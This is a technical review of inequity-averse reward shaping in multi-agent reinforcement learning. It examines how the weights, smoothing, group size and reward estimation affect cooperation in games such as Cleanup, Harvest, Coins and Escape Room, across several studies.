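Hughes and colleagues compare the heavy losses from fines with human experiments in which punishment also wasted much of the group's earnings. *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment* (2009) compared several kinds of simulated agents with the data from Fehr and Gächter's punishment experiments. It concluded that a dislike of being behind describes people well, although in some versions of the simulation, agents with this dislike punished far more than people do.

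People in the laboratory could target punishment more easily because they saw what everyone had contributed. An agent in Harvest sees at most who has earned a lot recently. It also has to be fined, probably many times, before it learns to avoid fines.

People could also choose how much to take away, and Fehr and Schmidt's enforcers take only enough to bring a free-rider down to their own level. The beam always takes 50. If it hits an agent that is 4 ahead, that agent ends up 45 behind the one that fired. An inequity-averse target then faces a far larger gap than the one that led to the shot. A fine closer in size to the lead would deter less, but it would also give the target less reason to fire back.

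## How results depend on the weights, the smoothing and the mix of agents

The conflicting Harvest results are hard to reconcile partly because Mohamed and colleagues do not report the weights they used. Anyone who uses inequity aversion in learning agents has to choose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the smoothing parameter $\lambda$, and which agents get the penalties. None of the studies in the table below reports both all of these choices and the alternatives it tried.

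### Published settings

| Study | Game | Agents | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Cleanup, Harvest | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | not stated |
| Yang and colleagues | Cleanup, small maps | 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Escape Room | 5 | 0 | 1 | not stated |
| Same | Cleanup | 3 and 7 | 0 | 0.03 | not stated |
| Same | Cleanup | 5 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
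| Same | Harvest | 7 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Same, with estimated rewards | Cleanup | 7 | 0.003 | 0.1 | not stated |

Hughes and colleagues swept $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but report only the pair that gave their strongest results, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. They do not say which values they tried, on which game, or how much worse the other values did. The pair is ambiguous because their experiments test the two penalties separately. Presumably, agents penalized for being ahead had $\beta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0$, and agents penalized for being behind had $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0$.

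Yang and colleagues compared inequity aversion with their own method, in which agents learn to give each other rewards. Their maps were 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, an episode lasted 50 steps, and there was no punishment beam. They tuned exploration and learning rates separately for each method, and for their own method they chose a maximum reward large enough to outweigh what an agent loses by cooperating. They report no tuning of the inequity weights. They set $\alpha$ to 0, which makes sense when agents cannot punish, but their $\beta$ of 0.05 was a value that had worked for five agents over 1,000 steps. The inequity-averse agents found apples, competed for them, and earned less than the agents that could reward each other. The comparison therefore shows little about how inequity aversion would do with weights chosen for these maps.

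Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each game and group size. Their best $\beta$ was about 33 times larger in Escape Room than in Cleanup. An Escape Room episode ends within five steps, so the penalty has little time to add up. In Cleanup, the penalty can add up over hundreds of steps, and it makes eating, the only way to earn anything, less attractive.

### Too weak or too strong

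An agent with a very small $\beta$ behaves like an ordinary learner, and one with a very large $\beta$ stops eating. In Cleanup, agents stopped eating in every tuning run with true rewards and a strong $\beta$, so Mohamed and colleagues settled on a weak penalty.

A version that adds a forecast of future reward to the comparison partly supports the proposed explanation that traces leave out a cleaner's future apples. With five agents that estimated each other's rewards, the forecast doubled the collective return. With seven such agents, it made no clear difference. They earned 1,006 with the forecast and 1,069 without it, both at a $\beta$ of 0.1. So agents that compared only past rewards could tolerate a penalty more than three times as strong as the one selected for true rewards.

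Besides relying on estimates, these agents had no penalty for the first 20,000 of 5 million training steps, unlike the agents with true rewards. Their early estimates were probably also poor, which would have weakened or distorted the penalty beyond that point. A strong $\beta$ may do most of its damage early in training, when few agents have learned to eat and the first one to do so is immediately ahead of everyone. Giving agents true rewards and switching the penalty on later would test this, but Mohamed and colleagues do not report such a test.

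The effect of $\alpha$ on fining is less obvious. Take five agents with a trace decay of 0.9405, and suppose that one of them is level with three bystanders and behind a rival. According to the reward formula, fining the rival pays if its lead exceeds

$$3 + \frac{0.24}{\alpha}.$$

Reducing $\alpha$ from the 2018 weight of 5 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 3.05 to 3.5 apples, which would leave the incentive to police almost intact. The threshold rises substantially only at much smaller weights, reaching 5.4 apples at $\alpha = 0.1$.

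Raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5 increases the reward for firing. An agent that fines a rival 4 ahead of it gains about 20 at $\alpha = 5$ but only about 1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the larger gain is much easier to learn from when rewards fluctuate. But a larger $\alpha$ also multiplies the loss of the agent that gets hit. In the example from the previous section, that agent's penalty in the first step is 23 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 229 at $\alpha = 5$. Its incentive to fire back grows by the same factor, and its critic has to predict losses in the thousands alongside rewards of 1 for apples. One shot can therefore start a fight if $\alpha$ is too high, though agents may never discover the benefit of firing if it is too low. None of these studies shows how results in Harvest change as $\alpha$ varies.

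Agents that take turns eating look unequal if the smoothing parameter $\lambda$ is too low. Setting it too high makes the penalty much larger for the same weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 roughly triples the total. A published weight is therefore of limited use without the $\lambda$ used with it.

The effect of the weights also depends on how agents are compared. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) rescales each agent's trace to lie between 0 and 1, based on the lowest and highest values it has reached so far in the episode. An apple still adds 1 to the agent's reward, but the penalty for being ahead cannot exceed $\beta$ per step, however large the lead. At $\beta = 0.05$, this deters a rich agent much less than the original formula does, so a designer who adopts the rescaling has to choose the weights again.

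### Which result counts as best

To choose weights, a designer needs a way to score the results. Mohamed and colleagues ran every candidate setting on three tuning seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial network and where apples appear. They scored each setting by its mean result minus one standard deviation, which favours settings that work on every seed. They did this once for collective return and once for Nash welfare, which rewards a group both for earning more and for sharing it equally:

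$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln\big(1+\max(\bar R_i + c,\,0)\big)\right) - 1.$$

Here $\bar R_i$ is agent $i$'s average return per episode late in training, and $c$ is a constant, equal to 5 in Escape Room and 0 in the other games. Apart from the added and subtracted 1, this is a geometric mean. If five agents earn 200 each, Nash welfare is 200. If four earn 250 and the fifth earns nothing, the total is the same but Nash welfare falls to 82.

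Whether inequity aversion looks like a good method can depend on which of these scores is used. In Cleanup with five agents, Mohamed and colleagues also trained groups whose members got a bonus when the others did well, without any penalty for inequality. These groups earned 1,530, compared with 964 for inequity-averse groups, but their Nash welfare was 70, compared with 178 for the inequity-averse groups. In the groups trained with the bonus, the two poorest members did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

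Of all 108 candidates for this game, agents with social value orientation, which aim for a target ratio between their own payoff and the average payoff of others, scored highest on collective return. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the forecast scored highest on Nash welfare. On new seeds, the first group collected 1,405 apples with a Nash welfare of 65. The second collected 1,353, which is 4 per cent fewer, but its Nash welfare was 270, about four times as high.

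Nash welfare can also be misleading. In Harvest, the highest value, 42, came from a control that rescaled each agent's own reward without considering the others. Ordinary learners scored 30 even though they stripped the orchard, because their returns were almost equally low. When $c = 0$, the formula also treats any negative return as zero, so an agent that loses 700 to fines counts the same as one that collects nothing. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report collective return and the poorest agent's return.

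After choosing a setting, they trained new agents with it from scratch on eight new seeds and reported only those runs. Tuning results are too optimistic because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If 108 settings were equally good, the best score would still be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by chance. One group of benevolent agents in Cleanup averaged 1,551 on the tuning seeds and 1,286 on the new ones.

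Three seeds are also too few to choose a setting reliably. When Mohamed and colleagues tuned social value orientation for collective return, the setting they picked earned 1,405 on new seeds, less than the 1,710 earned by the setting they picked for Nash welfare. The intervals overlap, so the second setting may not be better. If a setting collapses in one run out of eight, as the figures for Harvest suggest, tuning on three seeds will miss the collapse about two-thirds of the time.

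Weak tuning can also make a baseline look worse than it is. In a version of Cleanup where agents saw only part of the map, Mohamed and colleagues tuned with just two seeds, and ordinary learners with memory ended up with three apples.

Hughes and colleagues do not say whether they plotted the same runs they used to choose the weights. If they did, luck could exaggerate how well groups with these weights do, though it is unlikely to explain why they cooperate where ordinary learners fail.

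### Larger groups

In Cleanup, the results for true rewards are much worse with seven agents than with five. The table uses figures from Mohamed and colleagues, who tuned each method separately for each group size.

| Agents | Ordinary learners, return | Inequity-averse, return | Inequity-averse, Nash welfare | Inequity-averse, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 820 | 265 | 216 |
| 5 | 248 | 964 | 178 | 96 |
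| 7 | 313 | 345 | 41 | 11 |

With seven agents, inequity aversion has no clear advantage over ordinary learning. The 95 per cent interval for its return is 345 plus or minus 296, which implies that the spread between runs was about as large as the mean. Some groups probably cooperated while others earned almost nothing. Groups with a bonus for others' success earned far more, 2,609, but two of their seven members got nothing.

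In Cleanup, the selected $\alpha$ was 0 for both three and seven agents, so the reason Mohamed and colleagues suggest, that each agent has more others to fall behind, cannot explain the results there.

The formula's division by $N-1$ creates a different problem. In a larger group, an agent ahead of everyone else has less reason to clean but just as much reason to stop eating. Eating an apple adds the same total to that agent's penalty at any group size, but when another agent eats one, its penalty shrinks by only $1/(N-1)$ of that amount.

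The figures below come from the formula with $\beta = 0.03$ and a decay of 0.9405. Mohamed and colleagues may have used a different decay.

| Agents | Value to the leader of eating an apple | Value to the leader of another agent eating one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

With three agents, cleaning raises the leader's reward if the others gain more than two apples for each one it gives up; with seven, they have to gain almost six. Raising $\beta$ to 0.09 would restore the value of 0.25 in the group of seven, but the leader would then lose 1.5 in penalties for each apple it ate, more than the reward from the apple. In a large group, a weight large enough to encourage cleaning can also stop agents from eating.

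Large groups can still do well. The seven agents with estimated rewards and a $\beta$ of 0.1 earned about 1,000 and shared it fairly evenly, so leads were small and penalties low. In Escape Room with ten agents, groups with true rewards earned 3.8 of a possible 45, while groups with estimated rewards reached the maximum at every size tested from three to twelve. Both kinds of group use the same penalties, so a good outcome can exist even when agents with true rewards fail to learn it.

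### How many agents need the penalties

One agent with the penalty for being behind was enough to police a group of five in Harvest, but the penalty for being ahead worked in Cleanup only when most or all of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe the number needed inconsistently, as a "large proportion" of the population in one place and a "homogeneous guilty population" in another. They give no results for groups with two, three or four agents with this penalty, so the number at which cooperation breaks down is unknown.

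Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents, which are penalized for being ahead, as "quite exploitable". The reward formula shows why a mixed group has trouble. Suppose two of five agents are guilty. The other three value every apple in full, so they tend to eat more and take the lead, and nothing discourages them from getting further ahead. The guilty agents fall behind, their penalty disappears, and they become ordinary self-interested learners. They may still clean at times because they want apples too, but nobody who benefits from their work has a reason to take over the cleaning.

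This also gives designers a reason to leave the penalty out. If different companies each supplied one agent and cared only about its extrinsic reward, each would do better by setting $\beta$ to 0 while the others kept theirs positive. Choosing the weights would itself be a social dilemma. The problem does not arise in these experiments because one designer sets the weights for the whole group.

A mix based on human preferences would often fail Hughes and colleagues' stricter condition. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 30 per cent of people have a $\beta$ of 0, so the chance that a random group of five includes none of them is $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent. Hughes and colleagues were inspired by the finding that many but not all people are inequity-averse, yet their agents cooperate in Cleanup under a more uniform mix than the human one.

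Agents penalized for being behind may retaliate against each other, so a group with one such agent as an enforcer and several agents penalized for being ahead might do better than one whose agents all have the same weights. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a hybrid approach will probably be necessary, but they do not test this combination.

Hughes and colleagues call the mix of agents "an additional hyperparameter", a setting that the designer has to choose before training. With five identical agents and one penalty, the designer chooses only how many agents get the penalty, from none to all five, so there are six possibilities. If the agents have different abilities or positions, it also matters which of them get the penalty, and there are 32 possibilities. Adding the second penalty, or allowing different strengths, makes the number much larger. Hughes and colleagues warn that the choice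 matters particularly in games where agents face unequal outcomes.

### Weights from human data

Designers could avoid some of this search by measuring the weights in people. Mehta and Shah (2026) attempt this in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, using only the behavioural data from a brain-imaging experiment with 40 participants. In each trial, someone chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Participants sometimes chose for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every two to four trials, they rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

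Mehta and Shah used a regression to estimate how different outcomes changed these ratings. They define guilt as how much more a participant's happiness drops after a partner's bad outcome when the participant, rather than the partner, made the choice. The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39 and a one-sided p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with a large guilt effect, no effect or the opposite effect. They acknowledge that the result is not significant and treat the estimate as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

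They then trained two agents on a similar lottery game. The agents took turns choosing for both, over 20 rounds per episode. If the chooser took the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's expected value, the chooser's reward fell by $w$ times the shortfall. Unlike the penalty for being ahead, this penalty doesn't depend on the chooser's own payoff, so it applies even if the chooser did worse than its partner.

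| Weight $w$ | Share of safe choices | Combined return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.398 | 20.1 |
| 1.118 | 0.459 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for two | 0.484 | – |

The experiment gives little support for Mehta and Shah's conclusion that designers should "sweep less and measure more". The weight from the human data came closest to the human rate of safe choices, but each row for the agents comes from one training seed, so chance could account for the difference between weights of 1 and 1.118. Safe choices also rise with $w$ throughout the table, so a slightly larger weight might have matched people better.

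The units also don't match. The regression gives happiness points per bad outcome, but the reward formula multiplies an amount of money by the same number, and the paper gives no conversion. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have produced a weight of about 0.11, and the agents would probably have behaved almost selfishly. A meaningful weight would have to compare how much a partner's loss affects a participant's happiness with how much the participant's own gain or loss affects it.

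The match may not reflect guilt. Suppose a lottery pays 15 above or below its expected value. The partner gets the low outcome half the time, so the expected penalty is $7.5w$. An agent takes the lottery only if its expected value beats the safe payment by more than $7.5w$, as a risk-averse agent would. People may choose the safe payment because they dislike risk, even when nobody else is involved. Mehta and Shah compare their agents only with people choosing for two, so the comparison cannot separate guilt from risk aversion.

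The economic experiments described earlier are a more direct source of weights, because they measure how much money people give up to change an unequal outcome. Penalties accumulate in a trace with a decay of 0.9405, so the average human $\beta$ of 0.33 in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis corresponds to about 0.02 per step. This is close to the 0.03 that Mohamed and colleagues selected for Cleanup, although the agreement depends on a decay they do not report. The average human $\alpha$ of 0.47 becomes about 0.03, which is less than a hundredth of the 5 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues. With an $\alpha$ of 0.03, the agent in the earlier fining example would fire only at a rival more than 11 apples ahead, so a weight on the human scale would probably produce very little policing.

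## Comparing agents that differ or whose rewards are hidden

The inequity penalties compare rewards, so they work as intended only under two assumptions. First, differences in reward must reflect differences in cooperation, so that the agent ahead is the one that free-rides or over-harvests. Second, every agent must be able to observe every other agent's reward. Cleanup and Harvest satisfy both assumptions by design, because an apple is worth 1 to every agent, all agents have the same beams, and the software gives each agent everyone's reward traces.

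Outside such games, both assumptions often fail. Two people may earn different wages for the same work, and nobody can look up how much someone else enjoyed a meal. Hughes and colleagues argue against training agents on the group's total reward partly because that total may be private. Yet their own agents see a running record of each individual's rewards, which reveals more than a total would.

Two papers from 2026 try to relax these assumptions. Demir and colleagues study agents that earn different amounts for the same behaviour, and Mohamed and colleagues study agents that cannot see each other's rewards.

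### Two prisoners with different sentences

Demir and colleagues call a social dilemma asymmetric if two agents get different rewards in the same situation, for example when both cooperate. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Prisoner B has a previous conviction, which adds five years to B's sentence in every case. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

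| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The conviction therefore doesn't change the dilemma, but it makes comparisons between the prisoners misleading. If A cooperates and B defects, A serves three years and B serves five, so A counts as being ahead even though B exploited A.

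Applying the Fehr–Schmidt function to these payoffs shows the damage. B is behind in every cell, so B's $\beta$ has no effect. Defecting saves B a year and narrows the gap by 3, for a gain of $1 + 3\alpha$, so a stronger dislike of being behind gives B more reason to defect. A is ahead in every cell, and defecting would save A a year but widen the gap by 3, so A cooperates even with a defector if A's $\beta$ is above 1/3.

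With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ for both prisoners, A cooperates and B defects. A also loses 1.2 in utility for being ahead of B, who exploited A. Without the previous conviction, the same weights would allow both to cooperate.

Demir and colleagues address this by scaling each payoff to the player's own range. A's payoffs run from −3 to 0 and B's from −8 to −5. Subtracting each player's worst payoff and dividing by the width of the range, 3 for both, gives a new table.

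| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The prisoners' normalised payoffs are now equal when both make the same choice and differ only when one exploits the other. If both prisoners care about these payoffs, cooperating is a best reply to cooperation when $\beta \ge 1/3$, as it would be without the conviction. B still serves six years and A one when both cooperate, but the function no longer includes that difference.

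### Coins and Harvest with unequal pay

Demir and colleagues then trained agents in two games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent share a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

In the unequal version, one agent gets 1.5 per coin and the other gets 0.5. An agent loses twice its reward per coin when the other takes one of its coins, so the first agent loses 3 and the second loses 1. If both agents take coins of both colours equally often, each agent's gains and losses cancel out. Ordinary learners took coins indiscriminately, and their average return fell to zero.

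When both cooperate, the high-paid agent earns three times as much as the other, and an inequity-averse agent loses reward for this gap. With the published settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and a trace decay of 0.891, a high-paid agent that stays ahead keeps only about 0.12 of the 1.5 it gets from one of its own coins after penalties. This may explain why inequity aversion produced some cooperation in the experiment but was less effective for the high-paid agent.

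Their version of Harvest has ten agents. Five get a reward of 0.5 per apple, and the other five get 1.5. A beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under inequity aversion, the low-paid agents stopped moving, and the high-paid agents collected the remaining apples.

Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for being behind. They used $\alpha = 3$, and if all ten agents ate at the same steady rate, a low-reward agent would lose about 30 times as much to this penalty as it earned from apples. But by the same formula, a low-reward agent that stopped eating while the others continued would lose almost twice as much, because it would fall further behind the high-reward agents and also behind the other low-reward ones. Standing still is therefore probably a failure to learn rather than a best response. A low-reward agent is penalized heavily whatever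 it does, so it is hard for it to learn that eating reduces the penalty.

The high-paid agents scored well on sustainability in these runs, but the apples lasted because half of the group had stopped competing for them.

Demir and colleagues also tested agents with a social value orientation whose target was equal incomes. These groups earned more and spent less time out of play than inequity-averse groups. High-paid and low-paid agents hit others equally often, but the high-paid agents were out of play more often. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-paid agents were aiming at the high-paid ones.

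The incentives support this reading. An agent that is out of play for 25 steps earns nothing, and its trace falls to about 6 per cent of its earlier value, so removing a high-paid agent makes incomes more equal for a while. The measurements alone are less conclusive because they don't record who hit whom. High-paid agents could also have hit each other while competing for the same apples. Low-paid agents were more aggressive even among ordinary learners, so some of their aggression may not come from a preference for equality.

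### Rescaling, weighting and sharing estimates

To correct these incentives, Demir and colleagues change both inequity aversion and social value orientation. They rescale each agent's trace, give agents different weights, and let agents learn about distant agents through the ones they can see.

The rescaling is the prisoners' normalisation applied at every step:

$$\tilde e_i = \frac{e_i - m_i}{M_i - m_i}.$$

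Here $e_i$ is agent $i$'s current trace, and $m_i$ and $M_i$ are the trace's lowest and highest values so far in the episode. The formula is undefined until the agent receives its first reward, because $m_i$ and $M_i$ are both zero until then. Tripling an agent's rewards triples every term in the fraction and leaves the result unchanged. Two agents that eat at the same moments therefore always get the same result, even if one receives a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other 1.5.

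Next, each agent gets a multiplier $\phi_i$ that scales both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, to hold agents with more influence over the game to a stricter standard. In Harvest, the multiplier was 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones.

The last change deals with limited vision. Each agent stores an estimate of every other agent's rescaled trace, along with the time of its last update. If agent A can see agent B, A gets B's current value. If A can't see C, it takes the most recent estimate of C held by any agent it can see. Information about C can therefore reach A through B, but late. At a decay of 0.891, a trace loses half its value in about six steps without new rewards, so even a short delay can matter.

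This reduces how much information agents need but doesn't keep rewards private. A visible agent still has to reveal how well it is doing, and others have to pass that on accurately.

### What the changes achieve

With all three changes, both agents in Coins learned to collect only their own coins, and learned this faster than under ordinary inequity aversion. In Harvest, the low-paid agents went back to harvesting, returns rose, and the two types spent similar amounts of time out of play. The corrected version of social value orientation also removed the apparent targeting of high-paid agents. Each result comes from ten training runs.

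Demir and colleagues also tested agents whose rewards were equal but whose actions had different effects. In one version of Harvest, half of the agents had a beam with a larger radius. Ordinary inequity aversion improved the group's results but widened the gap between the two types of agent, and the corrected version closed it. In a version of Coins, one agent could take the other's coin and make only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. Here too, the corrected methods reached cooperation faster.

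The experiments always combine the three changes, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributes. In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so sharing estimates adds nothing and the improvement must come from the rescaling or the weights. In Harvest with unequal beams, the traces had about the same range for both types of agent. This left little difference in range for rescaling to correct, so the multipliers of 6 and 4 probably mattered more there.

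Demir and colleagues chose these multipliers by hand for each game and suggest that agents could learn them in future work. The values don't always follow the stated principle. In the version of Coins where one agent can influence which colours appear, that agent has a multiplier of 8 and the ordinary agent has 13.5. To use the method in a new game, a designer would have to know which agents are advantaged and search for multipliers that work.

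The multipliers also complicate the comparison with ordinary inequity aversion. Every multiplier in the corrected version is at least 4, so its nominal weights are several times larger. Rescaled traces never differ by more than 1, which limits the penalties, but some of the improvement may still come from a better overall penalty strength.

### Inequality that rescaling hides

Rescaling removes the reward gap between agents from the comparison, so the gap doesn't look like selfishness. But if the lower reward is itself unfair, the agents have no incentive to correct it. In the fully cooperative outcome of Coins, one agent receives three times as much reward as the other, but the penalty calculation counts their rewards as roughly equal.

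Demir and colleagues justify their approach by comparing it to progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. The multipliers fit this analogy because they can impose stronger obligations on high earners, but the rescaling removes the income differences that a progressive tax depends on.

The method can also hide inequality between agents that get the same reward for each apple. It is meant to measure agents against their potential, but it rescales each agent's trace by the highest value that trace has reached in the episode. Suppose one agent eats every 5 steps and another, stuck in a poor part of the orchard, eats every 20. The first gets four times as much reward, but with a decay of 0.891, their rescaled traces average about 0.80 and 0.41, less than a twofold difference. The poorer agent looks better off than it is because it has never done well enough to reach a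 high trace, so its trace is rescaled by a low maximum.

The rescaled comparison is better than the original if the designer wants to stop agents from exploiting each other while leaving their incomes as they are. It is a poor choice for making incomes more equal, which is the aim the Fehr–Schmidt function was built to represent.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

Sharing estimates still requires agents to reveal their rewards. The method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also requires this, though it compares expected future returns instead of past rewards. Mohamed and colleagues train each agent without using the other agents' rewards.

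The agents learn to recognise rewarding events from their own experience. An agent that has eaten apples has learned that moving onto one brings a reward of 1. When it receives the record of a neighbour doing the same, it can infer that the neighbour also got 1.

Formally, agent $i$ trains a model $f_i$ that predicts its reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It fits the model to its own rewards by minimising the squared error, then applies it to agent $j$:

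$$\tilde r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o'_j).$$

Here $o_j$ is agent $j$'s observation, $a_j$ is its action and $o'_j$ is its next observation. The estimate $\tilde r_{ij}$ is the reward $i$ would expect in $j$'s place. Agent $i$ keeps a trace of these estimates for every other agent and uses the traces in the usual inequity penalties. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference.

Self-reference recovers $j$'s true reward only if both agents get the same reward for the same event and $i$ has experienced that event. An agent that specialises in cleaning may stop eating apples, and its model could then stop predicting their reward accurately. To prevent this, each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own past experiences with a nonzero reward and continues to train on them.

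Rewards are harder to estimate for an event that no agent has experienced. In Escape Room, nobody gets the reward for reaching the open door until enough agents have pulled the lever. Groups whose members got a bonus for each other's estimated rewards never started cooperating there, because their models had no examples of a reward at the door to learn from.

Although rewards are hidden, each agent receives the complete observations and actions of all the others during training. The agents of Hughes and colleagues did not have this information. Mohamed and colleagues argue that an agent could get all of it by watching, which is true when every agent sees the whole map, as in their main experiments. When views are limited, however, each agent is given what its neighbours see, including places it can't see itself. After training, each agent's policy uses only that agent's own observation.

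### Crediting a cleaner with future apples

Traces leave out the apples that a cleaner will soon be able to eat. Mohamed and colleagues address this with the forecast mentioned earlier, which they call a look-ahead. It adds expected future reward to the trace:

$$x_{ij}^t = e_{ij}^t + \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,\gamma V_i(o_j^{t+1}).$$

$V_i$ is agent $i$'s own critic, applied to what agent $j$ sees next to estimate how much $i$ would earn from $j$'s position. The fraction puts this estimate on the same scale as the trace. An agent that earns a steady amount $\rho$ per step has a trace of $\rho/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ and a discounted future reward of $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying the future reward by the fraction gives the trace.

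Suppose one agent has just eaten the last ripe apple nearby and has a trace of 1, while a cleaner has a trace of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, each unit of expected future reward adds about 0.17 to an agent's score. If the critic's estimate of future reward is about 6 units higher from the cleaner's position than from the eater's, the look-ahead cancels the eater's lead. The eater is then not penalized for being ahead, so it has no reason to stop eating.

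But the look-ahead also counts the eater's future apples, so it narrows the gap only if the cleaner can expect more future reward than the eater. The eater could easily expect more, because it is already in the orchard while the cleaner is at the river. The critic's forecast also includes inequity penalties, which might reduce the value of eating while others clean. Mohamed and colleagues do not report the forecasts for cleaners and eaters, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

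### A more equal Cleanup

The table compares this version with three other groups of five agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Cleanup. Nash welfare is high when a group earns a lot and shares it evenly.

| Group | Collective return | Nash welfare | Poorest agent's return | Cleaning by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learners | 248 | 37 | 5 | not stated |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 | at least 71% |
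| Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead | 1,353 | 270 | 251 | 51% |
| Bonus for others' success, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 96% |

With estimated rewards and the look-ahead, each agent got about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The two poorest agents together still did somewhat more than their equal share of 40 per cent of the cleaning, but the poorest agent's return was close to the group's average of 271. The agents divided into eaters and cleaners in each of the other eight kinds of socially motivated group that Mohamed and colleagues compared.

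Of the groups tuned for collective return, the one with a bonus for others' success was the most productive, but it left its poorest agent with nothing. The inequity-averse group earned about 12 per cent less, although this difference is uncertain because the 95 per cent intervals overlap.

The agents with estimates probably did better than those with true rewards because only they had the look-ahead in this comparison. Without it, they earned about half as much, roughly 680, which is less than the 964 earned by the agents with true rewards. Hiding rewards therefore seems to have lowered their total reward, but the look-ahead more than made up for this. Training a group with true rewards and the look-ahead under the same full view would test this directly.

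The advantage also depends on group size. With three agents, the version with estimates and the look-ahead earned 664, though this varied widely between runs, while the version with true rewards earned 820. With seven agents, the version with estimates did much better, as described earlier.

In Harvest, agents that used estimated rewards and the look-ahead avoided the collapse to −1,935 seen with true rewards. But Mohamed and colleagues say the reward models worked worst in this game because the fine of 50 dominated training. With squared error, missing a fine completely counts 2,500 times as much as missing an apple. The models also relied on image features that each agent had learned for choosing actions, and these may have been poorly suited to recognising rewards.

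### When agents see only part of the map

The look-ahead stops working when agents have a limited view. Mohamed and colleagues repeated the experiments with each agent seeing only the 15 by 15 cells around it, as in the original games of Hughes and colleagues. They retuned the methods and trained for 7 million steps instead of 5 million. In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents with estimates and the look-ahead earned nothing.

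The estimated rewards had a correlation of between 0.98 and 0.99 with the true rewards, as high as with the full map, so poor estimates were not the cause. Two further tests in Cleanup suggest that the look-ahead was responsible.

| Inequity-averse agents with a limited view | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rewards | 111 | 0 |
| True rewards | 573 | 0 |

The look-ahead eliminated the return in both cases. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent's critic has learned to value places from the agent's own point of view, so it can misjudge a neighbour's prospects when the neighbour's window shows an unfamiliar part of the map. The agent then tries to close a gap that doesn't exist.

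The look-ahead may not be the only problem, since the agents with estimates earned just 111 without it. But they used weights chosen for the version with the look-ahead, while the agents with true rewards used weights chosen for their own version. This makes the difference between 111 and 573 hard to interpret.

Giving the agents a recurrent network, which can retain information about places they saw earlier, helped a little, and they earned about 400 with estimates and the look-ahead. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that judging a neighbour's situation from memory as well as the current window could make the method more robust, but they have not tried this.

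The limited view made little difference to agents that used the estimates in another way. These agents had no inequity penalty in their reward, but gave actions more weight in learning when others did well afterwards. They earned about 1,280 in Cleanup, roughly the same as with the full map, and 1,725 with memory. They also use their critics to assess neighbours, so they can make the same errors. But these errors only add noise to learning, whereas under the inequity penalty a wrongly estimated gap directly lowers the reward.

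### When agents value apples differently

The main experiments of Mohamed and colleagues assume that every agent gets the same reward from an apple. They also tested a version of Cleanup where two of the five agents got a reward of 2 per apple and the others got 1. An agent using self-reference can't detect this difference, because it assumes that an apple is worth as much to other agents as to itself.

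The inequity-averse group that used estimated rewards still shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Its poorest agent earned 224, compared with 117 in the group that used true rewards. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much.

Agents that could see the true rewards did not correct this difference either. The high-value agents among them ate about as many apples as the rest, though the results varied more between runs. Because the agents with better information did not use it, it is hard to tell whether self-reference misleads agents. Mohamed and colleagues suggest testing agents that see true rewards and receive a strong penalty for being ahead, since those agents would respond to the difference. This test may be difficult to run in Cleanup, where a strong penalty with true rewards made agents stop eating.

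When rewards are unequal, self-reference has much the same effect as the rescaling of Demir and colleagues. In their version of Harvest, a low-reward agent using self-reference would value a high-reward neighbour's apple at 0.5, the same as its own. If both ate equally often, the agent would see no gap and have no reason to attack or stop moving. Unlike with rescaling, it would still see the full difference if the neighbour ate more apples. Neither paper tests this combination.

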